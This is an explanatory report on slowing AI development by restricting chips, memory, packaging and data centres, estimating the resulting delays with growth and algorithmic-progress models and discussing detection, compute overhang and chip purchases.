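# Slowing AI by Restricting Chips and Data Centres: Methods, Size of the Delay and Detection

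## How chips and data centres limit AI development

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. To train one, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on many thousands of AI chips at once. AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models, and the best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. The computing power used is called compute, which people measure either in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. A few companies make the chips, a single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest groups of chips draw as much electricity as a city.

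Some people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast want to slow it by restricting hardware. Their proposals range from private purchases of chips to international treaties. How much any of these could slow AI depends on where compute comes from, how fast the supply grows and how much already exists.

### From the lithography machine to the training run

The chip supply chain starts with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, cites an estimate that ASML spent 17 years and $9 billion developing the technology. A second supplier would probably take less than 17 years because it would already know that the technology works, but even a fast one would still need years.

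ASML's machines go to chip plants, or fabs. TSMC, based in Taiwan, has the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Its closest rivals are Samsung and Intel. Even TSMC takes years to bring a new plant into production. It started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

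Silicon from a fab needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become an AI chip. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a method known as CoWoS, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. The shortage lasted months, which suggests that packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs.

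Memory looks like the harder constraint to remove. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025. Buyers now reserve memory years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $118 billion of the $390 billion falls due after January 2028.

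The effect of a restriction depends heavily on which of these inputs it targets. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor silicon. The rest goes into phones, laptops and other products. A modest cut in fab output might therefore slow AI very little, since AI companies could outbid phone makers. A cut in packaging or high-bandwidth memory would fall almost entirely on AI.

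Nvidia sells more finished AI chips than any other company, so its accounts are a quick public indicator of how much hardware is being shipped. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026. Revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the following quarter, to 25 October, which Tom's Hardware puts at 110 per cent above the year before.

The chips then need a building, cooling and a grid connection. Many firms can build a data centre, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting enough power can take longer than construction. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran gas turbines at its first Memphis site while it waited for enough electricity from the grid.

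The largest operating site that Epoch AI tracks is Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, which is more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego draws on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 per cent of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could be larger than the New Carlisle site. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

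Most of the money for the AI build-out comes from a handful of cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (Mint, 2026) gives a figure of $410 billion for 2025. Not all of this money buys AI hardware. About a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter, for example, went outside its cloud division. Still, any attempt to slow the build-out by spending against it would face budgets on this scale.

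Operators use AI chips mainly to train new models, run the many smaller experiments that precede a training run, and serve existing models to users. Mostly, the same hardware works for all three, so an operator can move it between them. The hardware can also change hands. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of that compute serves customers other than the leading AI developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. A frontier developer can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share.

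### Stock and flow

The chips already installed are the stock, and the new chips that arrive each year are the flow. Nearly every proposal to restrict hardware would stop or slow the flow but leave the stock in use.

By early 2026, the stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, the industry-standard chip in 2023, measured by peak performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Most of this stock is nearly new because sales have grown so fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chip had ever worn out, chips more than *a* years old would provide a share of 2.5^(−a) of the total computing power. Chips delivered in the last year would then provide 60 per cent of the total, and those delivered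 in the last two years 84 per cent.

This has an odd consequence for a ban. Suppose that every delivery stopped tomorrow and that each chip worked for exactly *L* years. After *t* years the share of today's compute still running would be

(1 − 2.5^(t−L)) / (1 − 2.5^(−L)).

Epoch AI estimates that a chip is likely to last three to six years. If chips last three years, 64 per cent of today's compute would remain two years into a total ban; if they last six, 98 per cent would. Fitzgerald quotes Google as expecting its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and forty. Under a ban, chip lifespans would probably be closer to six years than three, because owners often retire working chips when better ones go on sale, and there would be no better ones to buy.

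If chip deliveries stopped completely, almost all existing chips would therefore still be running two years later, but the stock would not grow. On the same trend, it would otherwise have become about six times larger, so the world would have between a tenth and a sixth of the compute it was heading for. If deliveries over the next twelve months were instead half of what the trend implies, the stock would still grow by about 75 per cent, ignoring retirements. The effect on the pace of AI development has to be calculated separately, because better methods also let developers do more with the same chips.

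The ASML machines already installed in fabs are also a stock, so existing fabs can keep making chips under an embargo on new machines. The further up the supply chain a restriction is, the longer it takes to affect data centres and the longer its effects then last. There is a smaller buffer downstream, because some time passes between a chip's sale and its first use.

### Where a restriction could act

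A private group could buy new chips at the market price and keep them out of use. Governments, or sellers with enough market power, could raise the price through taxes, tariffs or lower output, and leave buyers to decide which projects to drop. Residents, courts and legislatures can block data centres, so that chips have nowhere to run. Export denial keeps chips or chip-making equipment from named countries but does not by itself reduce world production. States could also threaten or attack data centres and fabs, and force is the only one of these methods that destroys installed chips. Formal rules can limit what owners do with chips they already have. When reporting, monitoring and penalties back these rules, they are called formal compute governance.

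### Who wants to slow AI, and who does not

People are interested in restricting hardware partly because the alternatives seem hopeless. Yglesias, an American policy columnist, had assumed that regulating AI would mean regulating the whole global research community, which he saw no way to do. It seemed to him that regulators could instead start with the one Dutch company that every advanced chip factory depends on.

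The broader argument for slowing AI predates the current spending boom. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend years on the hugely ambitious project of making a superintelligence safe, yet dismiss slowing AI as too ambitious to discuss. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten possible ways to slow AI, including reducing access to compute, for example through regulation of production and trade, choices by sellers, or purchases of compute. Grace argues that the first guess about whether such measures are worth doing should be a strong "probably", though she does not claim to know that any of them is.

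She supports it with cases in which societies held back a technology or research over worries about safety or ethics, despite the money or lives at stake. These include human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research. She also cites penicillin, which was delayed even though nobody was trying to stop it. Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that the economic forces behind a technology are weaker than people assume. The examples show that valuable technologies can be delayed, but they are weaker evidence about AI in 2026, when four companies plan to spend over $700 billion in a year, than they were about AI in 2022.

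Another of her points is less affected by the change in scale. She insists that real outcomes depend on finite quantities, and she thinks that people who discuss AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. On that view, a rule that fails to stop every dangerous project is worthless, and a delay that cannot last forever is no delay at all. If she is right, a hardware restriction should be judged by how many months of delay it produces and what must be given up to get them.

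David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wants governments to go much further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced AI chips, including the fabs. He argues that AI progress now depends on hardware made by a few firms in the United States and allied countries, and that removing this hardware would spare the world a choice between unrestrained AI and pervasive surveillance of everyone who might build it. He also thinks dismantling the supply chain will get harder as chips spread and the technology for making them improves. The 12 per cent figure counts against closing the leading fabs outright, because most of the chips lost would have nothing to do with AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, favours an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development and monitor large collections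 of chips.

Grace collects several arguments against slowing AI. One is that pressure in the United States would slow the most careful developers and give someone worse the lead in an arms race. Other opponents argue that coordination among all the relevant countries is hopeless, or that delay is futile because it only postpones the danger by a few years. Delay could also harm people who are ill now, since advanced AI might cure diseases and they cannot wait indefinitely.

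The race objection is stronger against some methods than others. Blocking American data centres would not affect foreign ones, whereas cutting output at ASML or TSMC would affect every country that relies on them. Either would hit the United States hardest. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 per cent in China. The United States could therefore slow down somewhat before China caught up on hardware, though a cut that left out China's own chip production would narrow the gap.

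In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" AI that does AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, judges that some preparation is justified but that a decision to slow the frontier "should not be taken lightly". It objects to a general ban on data centres because the ban would also take away computing power that could go to medicine or to defences against AI. It would rather set thresholds for risky automated research and, once a company crosses one, direct chips towards serving users or safety work. Most of the methods above cannot distinguish between these uses of compute. In the meantime, IFP wants more American data centres and tighter controls on chips for rivals.

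### Three meanings of "detect"

Suppose that someone did restrict hardware. Whether an outsider could detect it is three questions, and the same evidence will not answer them all.

It is hard to tell whether progress has slowed at all, even for hardware, where sales figures exist. Quarterly additions to computing capacity grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown in the later data, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia then took in nearly $20 billion from Rubin in the quarter to October, which fits the lull explanation, although revenue is only a rough guide to computing power.

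Even if a slowdown were confirmed, researchers would still have to identify its cause. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Shortages of memory, power and land are already holding back the build-out, so researchers would have to separate the effect of a deliberate restriction from the effects of these shortages.

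A single hidden cluster can break a rule without noticeably changing worldwide totals, so detecting evasion means finding particular chips in particular buildings. Epoch AI's public tracker, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements, covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. Much of the remainder is outside the tracker's scope rather than hidden. But Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a covert project would have good reason to stay small.

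## How much delay a cut in compute produces

Removing half of the world's AI chips would leave developers with as much compute as they had only a few months earlier, because compute grows so fast. The natural way to measure a cut is therefore by how long ago developers had the compute that remains.

### Cutting the level

A level cut lowers compute by a fixed share and leaves its growth rate alone. Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate *g* and the cut divides it by *k*. Developers then reach every later amount of compute behind schedule by

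delay = ln *k* / *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth makes *g* equal to ln 5, or 1.61 a year, so halving compute costs 0.43 years, about five months. Removing 90 per cent costs about 17 months, and removing a tenth costs 24 days.

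Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. If methods improve at their own continuous rate *a*, whatever happens to the chips, the delay in reaching a given capability shrinks to

delay = ln *k* / (*g* + *a*).

If methods become three times as efficient each year, *a* is ln 3, or 1.10. Halving compute then causes a delay of only about three months, and removing 90 per cent causes a delay of ten months.

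The world's computing capacity grows more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts the growth in capacity at 2.6-fold a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, halving compute causes a delay of almost nine months if methods don't improve and four months if they improve threefold a year. Compute for frontier training now grows fivefold a year, partly because leading developers hold a growing share of the world's chips. Once they can't increase that share any further, their compute will grow at the slower rate too, and the same cut will delay them longer.

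These figures assume that the cut takes effect overnight, which is unlikely because most restrictions act only on new chips. Suppose a group bought half of every year's output, left the installed stock alone, and hardware would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. After one year the world would have 70 per cent of the compute it was heading for, which puts hardware about five months behind. After two years it would have 58 per cent and be seven months behind. The delay would approach nine months and then stop growing, however long the purchases went on. (What they would cost is a separate problem.)

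### Cutting the growth rate

A growth cut lowers the rate at which compute grows, so the gap from the old trend keeps widening. A cap on the number of chips made each year has this effect, whereas buying a constant share of them does not. If growth falls from *g* to *g*′ and methods improve independently at rate *a*, a milestone that was *T* years away arrives late by

delay = *T* × (*g* − *g*′) / (*g*′ + *a*).

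If compute is growing fivefold a year, halving its continuous growth rate leaves growth of about 2.2-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year throughout, this cut delays a milestone one year away by five months and one five years away by about two years.

The delay is much longer if methods slow down along with compute. Halving the growth of compute would then also halve the rate at which methods improve, and the milestone five years away would take ten years to reach, about three years longer than if methods kept improving at the same rate. Researchers disagree about whether methods would slow down.

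### Why algorithms might slow down too

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months.

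Their model has two parts. Time horizon, *Y*, depends on the compute used for training, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

The exponent λ sets how much faster discoveries come when researchers have more compute for experiments. Because the exponent β is positive, the better the algorithms already are, the more experimental compute it takes to improve them by another one per cent. The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe research in general, with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues replaced researchers with experimental compute.

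If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of algorithms settles at λ/β times the growth of experimental compute. Any faster and ideas would become hard to find too quickly for the experiments to keep up; any slower and the extra experiments would speed things up again. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, which gives

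growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Because horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been constant. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

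One test of whether ε is constant used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A fit with one shared slope for all 30 data points had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on parallel lines. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which wastes some compute on the largest, and adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

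This is decent evidence about training compute, over about four orders of magnitude, although the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It is not evidence about what drives algorithmic progress, because the test held algorithms fixed. For that half of the model, they rely on its plausibility and on the fact that compute and horizons rose together, but many other things also rose in those years, including the number of researchers.

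The forecasts use OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models are forecast to reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models meet the stricter standard later, after more time in the period of slow growth.

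The calendar dates depend on the doubling time measured up to 2025, and a faster trend would make them all earlier. They also assume a slowdown in compute growth that has not begun. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported in November 2026 that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

Some of the model's simplifications matter little. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But when they let ε fall as compute rises, as the flattening in the Llama data hints it might, the delays became longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

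A more serious limitation is that the forecasts leave out AI systems that speed up AI research without more compute. In the extreme case, called a software-only singularity, each generation of AI finds better algorithms for the next, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. This cannot happen in the model because the labour of researchers, human or AI, never limits progress there. The paper states that its forecasts hold only until such a process starts, if it does.

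Dividing a quantity that grows exponentially at rate *g* by *k* delays it by ln *k* / *g*. In the model, if algorithms depend entirely on compute, a permanent level cut in compute eventually delays them by the same amount. Halving compute would at first cause a delay of about three months, as in the formula with independent algorithms, and the delay would then rise towards five months as the missing experiments took effect. Whether algorithms depend on compute therefore changes the delay from a level cut by about two months, but it matters far more for a growth cut.

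If a total ban on new chips froze compute, the equation for algorithms would still yield progress with *E* constant, but at a rate that falls steadily as the easier ideas run out. The proportional rule wrongly implies that horizons would stop rising in this case, because it describes only the steady state reached while compute keeps growing.

### Innovations that needed few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with this. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

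Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, which researchers could check without training a full model. Some of these still needed a large cluster for a short time.

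Barnett also found that limiting researchers to either eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list. He concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" algorithmic progress.

But his data also show that innovations required more compute over time. Among those that used more than a negligible amount, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity across the list grew about 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. That cap would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier training used in 2025.

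### What the disagreement turns on

Barnett asked whether an innovation could have happened at all under a cap, while Whitfill and colleagues studied how fast innovations come. A laboratory with eight chips can run any experiment that fits on them, but it may need a hundred experiments to find one idea that works, and it has to wait for each. Barnett counted only the experiments in the final publications, and he acknowledges that this misses failed attempts and later checks that an idea still holds in large models. He also notes a bias in the other direction, because researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully and might look for different ideas. His result is good evidence that a cap would not stop discovery, but much weaker evidence that discovery would continue at the same pace.

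Counting innovations also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute the main innovations save. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They tested the innovations they could by removing them from small models, and found that these accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. They judged from other studies that the remaining innovations would add less than another tenfold at that scale.

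Most of the missing gain came from innovations whose advantage grows with compute. They trained Transformers alongside LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They estimate that the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models.

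Eight chips were enough to discover the Transformer, Barnett's best example, but most of its value may have appeared only when developers trained much larger models. If so, a restriction on compute could deprive developers of most of the benefit of such discoveries even if it prevented none of them. A University of Chicago group goes further in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, concluding from a literature review and some small tests that the largest advances had historically needed a lot of compute even to develop and validate.

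How much a cut in compute delays AI depends partly on how easily researchers can substitute labour for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite results with two versions of its economic model. In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so more researchers (or AI systems doing research) could make up for missing chips. The alternative version assumes that experiments near the frontier need more compute as AI models grow. Labour and compute are then strong complements, and adding researchers without adding chips achieves little. The historical data are not good enough to show which version is right.

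AI companies hold better data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list what they would like the companies to publish:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies
- how research budgets divide between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research
- what share of technical advances AI systems produce.

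With such figures, researchers could look for a period when a company's experimental compute grew slowly while its research workforce, human and AI, grew fast. Steady algorithmic progress through that period would support Barnett's view, and a slowdown would support that of Whitfill and colleagues. Randomly giving some teams more compute than others would provide clearer evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI research can already accelerate by itself. They say this requires a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency to speed up further gains by more than one per cent, with compute and human labour fixed. Research productivity would have to rise by at least 15 per cent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.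 That figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Past that threshold, withholding new chips would no longer prevent acceleration, but it could still weaken it. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a cut in compute would also cut AI labour. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, and every agent takes computing power that could have gone to experiments or customers. Escaping the compute bottleneck is more plausible if the installed chips remain and are used more cleverly than if they disappear.

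### How fast algorithms improve

The rate *a* in the delay formula is very uncertain. The usual starting point is the estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. The paper also found that more compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had over the previous decade.

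Several other approaches give roughly the same figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* collects some of them, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the prices of running open models, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues obtained 3.5-fold from their horizon data, but their 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the central figures are less certain than their agreement suggests.

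Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, gives an estimate of progress that is above the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says progress could be tenfold a year or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, counting clever algorithms, as Barnett did, misses a large part of what *a* measures.

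MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the least compute needed to match a given capability level falls after a model first reaches that level. A commenter on the version posted to LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Comparing later models with these exaggerates the improvement. The objection seems right for a leading developer, and a rate between threefold and tenfold a year is more credible there. The higher rate is more relevant to someone trying to match an existing model with little compute, as a covert project might.

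The table gives the delay in months from halving compute, on the assumption that methods improve independently of it.

| Growth of compute per year | No algorithmic progress | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, but this range changes the estimated delay by only a few months because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. At any plausible rate, halving compute delays AI by at most nine months.

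### Moving chips around

All of these calculations assume that a cut falls evenly on everything a developer does. A developer that cared most about its next model would instead cut inference, which means running finished models for users, before research and development, which includes training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025. If it lost a fifth of its chips, it could maintain its research compute by cutting inference by 40 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so it would have to cut inference by about half to do the same.

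Within research, the final training run is even easier to protect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI could have lost most of its chips and still carried out those final runs, but it would have had to give up the experiments it used to work out how to do them.

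Developing a new model does not always require a bigger final run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher. An outsider who tracked only the size of final runs would probably have been wrong to infer a cut in total compute.

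Taking chips away from users is expensive because inference brings in the revenue that pays for more compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers also cannot redirect every chip that runs their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not control the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Reallocation therefore helps developers most when a restriction is short or small. Over several years, a developer that cut service to its customers would have less money to bid for chips.

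Leading developers could also offset a cut by taking chips from other users. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. If the world's compute halved, those two could in principle keep the same amount by doubling their share, leaving less for other cloud customers.

If the two companies absorbed a cut by taking a larger share of the world's compute, their growth would slow sooner. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. Doubling their share at once to absorb a cut would use up those two and a half years of extra growth. They would then reach the limit on their share sooner and have to grow at the world's slower rate. A worldwide level cut might therefore not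 affect frontier models for a year or two but still delay them eventually.

### When a restriction ends

Restrictions may not last, and what happens after one ends depends on how large a compute overhang has built up. A compute overhang is unused capacity to train much larger models, which developers could use immediately.

Stored chips leave the largest overhang, because the computing power already exists and its owner can sell it or switch it on. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that installing delivered hardware took about three months, and by the end of the year it was taking only weeks. A small store of chips would be available almost at once. A very large one would take longer, because cloud companies would have had little reason to build data centres for chips they could not buy.

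The overhang also fades if the rest of the industry keeps growing. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips that made up 5 per cent of it when they were stored would make up only about 0.3 per cent three years later. But releasing a store that had taken half of every year's output would double the compute in use and remove most of the delay within months.

If governments or residents block data centres, the effect depends on whether chip makers keep producing. If they continue, either for customers elsewhere or for storage, the chips would be ready when construction resumed. If they cut production, the overhang would be idle factory capacity. In both cases developers would still have to wait for buildings and grid connections.

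A restriction that stopped chip plants from being built would leave almost no hardware overhang, because the chips would never have been made. New plants take years to open, and until they did, compute would grow from its lower level, so the delay would last beyond the end of the restriction. Pent-up demand could still speed up the next round of building.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used overhang as an argument against delay in February 2023. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* explains the reasoning. The later human-level AI arrives, the cheaper and more plentiful compute will be, so developers could immediately scale up and quickly build far more capable systems. If they build human-level AI when it takes nearly all the compute they can get, the shortage of chips slows the next step and gives people longer to learn from the system they have.

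The argument is strongest against a restriction that stores chips and then ends abruptly. Suppose developers could use no new chips for three years while production kept growing 2.5-fold a year. When the restriction ended, they would have almost 16 times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45, so training on 16 times the compute with the same algorithms would lengthen the time horizon about 3.5-fold. That is roughly one year's progress on the trend up to 2025, arriving in a single generation of models. This would be alarming for anyone relying on small steps between models to discover dangers, though the jump is considerably smaller than the sixteenfold increase in compute.

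One reply is that developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without the restriction, and everyone has had three extra years. Whether those years are worth the jump depends on how people use them and on whether safety work done on weaker models is still useful for stronger ones. People who expect it to transfer badly have more reason to worry about the jump.

A different objection, made in Obsolete, is that Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to expand AI chip production less than a year after he warned about overhang. That expansion would make compute more abundant and the overhang larger. The inconsistency suggests that OpenAI gave the overhang argument little weight, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anyone who accepts the overhang argument has a reason to restrict chip production before the plants exist and to avoid stockpiles.

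People who run a restriction can also plan for its end. They could release stored chips gradually or destroy them, and one proposal for an international agreement would have both sides ready to destroy their chips if the agreement collapsed. A private buyer who goes bankrupt, or a government that loses an election, may not be able to decide what happens to the chips.

How bad the jump would be also depends on how much compute developers need to discover better algorithms. If Barnett is right that they need little, algorithms would keep improving during the restriction. The restriction would then cause a shorter delay, and when it ended, developers would have better algorithms and a stockpile of chips to run them on. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, developers would still have to run the ones they had missed, so some of the delay would outlast the restriction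 even if every stored chip came back into use.

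## Buying chips to keep them out of use

Anyone with enough money could buy AI chips and store them unused, without a new law or treaty. But withholding a fifth of the year's chips might reduce the supply to everyone else by less than a fifth, because the purchases would raise the price and give manufacturers a reason to make more.

### How withheld chips affect other buyers

The size of the effect depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. Let *s* be the elasticity of supply and *d* the elasticity of demand among ordinary users, and suppose the new buyer takes a quantity equal to a share *b* of the original market. If the price rises by a fraction *p*, manufacturers make *s* × *p* more chips and ordinary users buy *d* × *p* fewer. Together these have to supply the buyer's *b*, so

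price rise = *b* / (*s* + *d*)

fall in other users' purchases = *b* × *d* / (*s* + *d*).

The table shows this calculation for a buyer who takes 20 per cent of the market when *d* is 1. The delays come from the formula for a level cut and leave out algorithmic progress, which would shorten them.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Extra output | Fall in other users' purchases | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.6-fold a year |
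|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 51 days | 85 days |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24 days | 40 days |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 5% | 12 days | 20 days |

(The formulas are approximations for small changes. With fixed supply and a constant demand elasticity of 1, the price would really rise by 25 per cent.)

All these elasticities are assumptions. Customers with a fixed dollar budget have a demand elasticity of 1, and a cloud company that has already set its capital spending for the year is roughly in that position. A company determined not to fall behind would raise its budget if prices rose, so its elasticity would be lower.

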